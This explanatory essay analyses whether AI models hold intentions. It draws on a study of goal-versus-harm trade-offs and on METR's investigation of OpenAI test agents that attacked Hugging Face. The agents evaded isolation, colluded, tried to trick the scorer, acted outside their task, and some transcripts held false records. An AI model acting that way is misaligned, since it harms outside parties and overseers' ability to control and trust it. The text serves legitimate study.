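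They first asked the model to compare pairs of goals and say which would be worse to lose, then to compare pairs of harms and say which was more severe. They used the answers to score each goal for importance and each harm for severity. The scores matched the model's choice in 99 percent of the comparisons between goals and 98 percent of those between harms, so its rankings were very consistent.

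Next they stated each conflict in a few lines and had the model answer with one of two letters. They measured its preference by the *margin*, the logarithm of the odds that it would choose the harmful option. A margin of 0 means that both options are equally likely. They predicted the margin with the formula

margin ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 56 percent of the variation among conflicts that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Allowing the effect of a goal to depend on the harm barely improved this.

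An interpretationist could take these results as a sign that the model has fairly coherent preferences, but those preferences look more like a weighted sum than like two commitments. Under Bratman's filter, an agent committed to avoiding a harm would exclude the harmful option whatever goal was at stake. In this formula, a more important goal multiplies the odds of choosing the harmful option by the same factor, however severe the harm.

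The preferences also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the conflict. They wrote fictional scenarios for 94 of the conflicts and varied what the model had to do:

| Presentation of the conflict | Harmful option |
|---|---|
| Scenario, answer with one of two letters | 37.5% |
| Scenario, describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, carry out the next action with a tool | 73.8% |
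| Mailbox, with the relevant messages open and the harmful option pointed out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the messages open but nothing pointed out | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the messages still to be found | 2.8% |

The first figure is a probability calculated from the model's output, and the others are the shares of responses or runs that ended in harm. The first three rows use the same scenario and facts. The stakes are no higher when the model has to use a tool, yet it chose the harmful option almost twice as often as when it answered with a letter.

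Adding a scenario to the short description had a large effect too, in the direction of refusal. The researchers compared the margins with and without a scenario and fitted the line

margin with scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin without scenario.

If the model is evenly split on a conflict in its short form, the line predicts a margin of −7.53 with a scenario, or about a 1 in 1,900 probability of choosing harm. Although the model chose harm at a very different rate with a scenario, the order of the conflicts by how much they inclined it towards harm was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that the order stayed the same.

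Differences in belief might explain the changes. A model might treat a list of tools as a sign that the user expects it to act, or treat a fictional scenario as more realistic than a bare choice. The model could then still have a coherent set of goals, but these explanations need separate evidence, such as whether its answers about what the user expects also change.

The model took the harmful action in only 2.8 percent of the runs, but it seldom refused either. In 84 percent of the runs it did neither, and about one in six of the remaining 16 percent ended in harm. Another language model classified the runs, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 25 of the 30 he checked. An observer who saw only the low rate of harm might conclude that the model was committed to avoiding harm, when in most runs it had never reached the point of deciding.

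Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether the model acted on its choices. After it answered with a letter, they told it to act by calling a tool. In some runs they inserted the letter themselves, making it look like the model's own answer. The model took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time when the inserted letter chose harm, and about 3 percent of the time when it was a refusal.

This resembles an intention, because an earlier choice settles a later action. But the model followed the inserted letter even when it would rarely have chosen that letter itself. Its action seems to have depended on the record of a choice rather than on a commitment that existed before the record. A person might similarly act on a note in his own handwriting without remembering why he wrote it. To test for a more lasting commitment, researchers could put unrelated work between the choice and the action,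 or give the model a minor reason to reconsider, since an intention in Bratman's sense should survive both.

The model may also have been ranking its instructions, since the goal came from the prompt and its reluctance to cause harm presumably came from training. Researchers could test this by stating an order of priority in the prompt and then reversing it, without changing the facts or the form of the answer. If the model's choices also reversed, the stated order would explain them better than two standing commitments would. Researchers could also tell the model that its goal was already safe, much as Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that an ambulance was on its way. If the model still took the harmful action, it wasn't acting to protect the goal.

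### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to explain why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The transcripts included the agents' *chains of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

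The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and submit a piece of data called a flag as proof. Many tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, more than to find the answers to their tasks. Part of its evidence was that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Many were also confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The agents wrote in their messages and chains of thought that they hoped records of other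 ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer made its decisions.

These facts come close to the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, in which an analyst guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still acts. The agents could already get the flags and attacked anyway, so getting the flags can't have been their whole reason. The behaviour of one agent, which had coordinated much of the earlier work on tricking the scorer, also suggests another reason. It played a smaller part in the attack. It hoped the attack would also reveal a way to alter the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found none. METR notes, however, that this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

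The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An investigator who knew the scoring rule but not what the agents believed would have thought the attack pointless, and might have invented another aim to explain it. METR could avoid this mistake because it had the agents' chains of thought.

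Understanding the scorer and obtaining answers are rival explanations of the attack, but they don't conflict as intentions, because an agent could pursue both as ways of passing the test. Passing the test and obeying the rules conflict more. The instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified weakness, and agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Even so, over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack joined in. Recognising that the attack was outside their task doesn't show that they also intended to obey the rules. They may have had a single intention and acted on it despite what they recognised, like the smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but carries on.

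Some agents also seem to have put the group before their own tasks. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, to give the others information. They could have had two conflicting commitments and settled the conflict in favour of the group. But recruiters often looked for agents with little budget left, or that thought they had already spoiled their chances, so many volunteers had little to lose. METR also says that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may therefore have been following an order of priority among instructions rather than a standing commitment to help each other.

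METR states its conclusion about the agents' motive cautiously and calls its answers preliminary. Its investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. At least 96 transcripts also contained false records of what an agent had done, although all those that METR found were small experiments.

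METR couldn't run new tests on the research model that about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on, because OpenAI had deactivated it. With access to the model, investigators could repeat the situation in a safe simulation and tell some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the flag. If those agents submitted their flags without attacking Hugging Face while the others attacked it, this would strongly support METR's conclusion. To find out whether the agents were helping their peers or obeying them, investigators could tell some agents that messages from other agents carry no authority, and see whether they still joined the attack.
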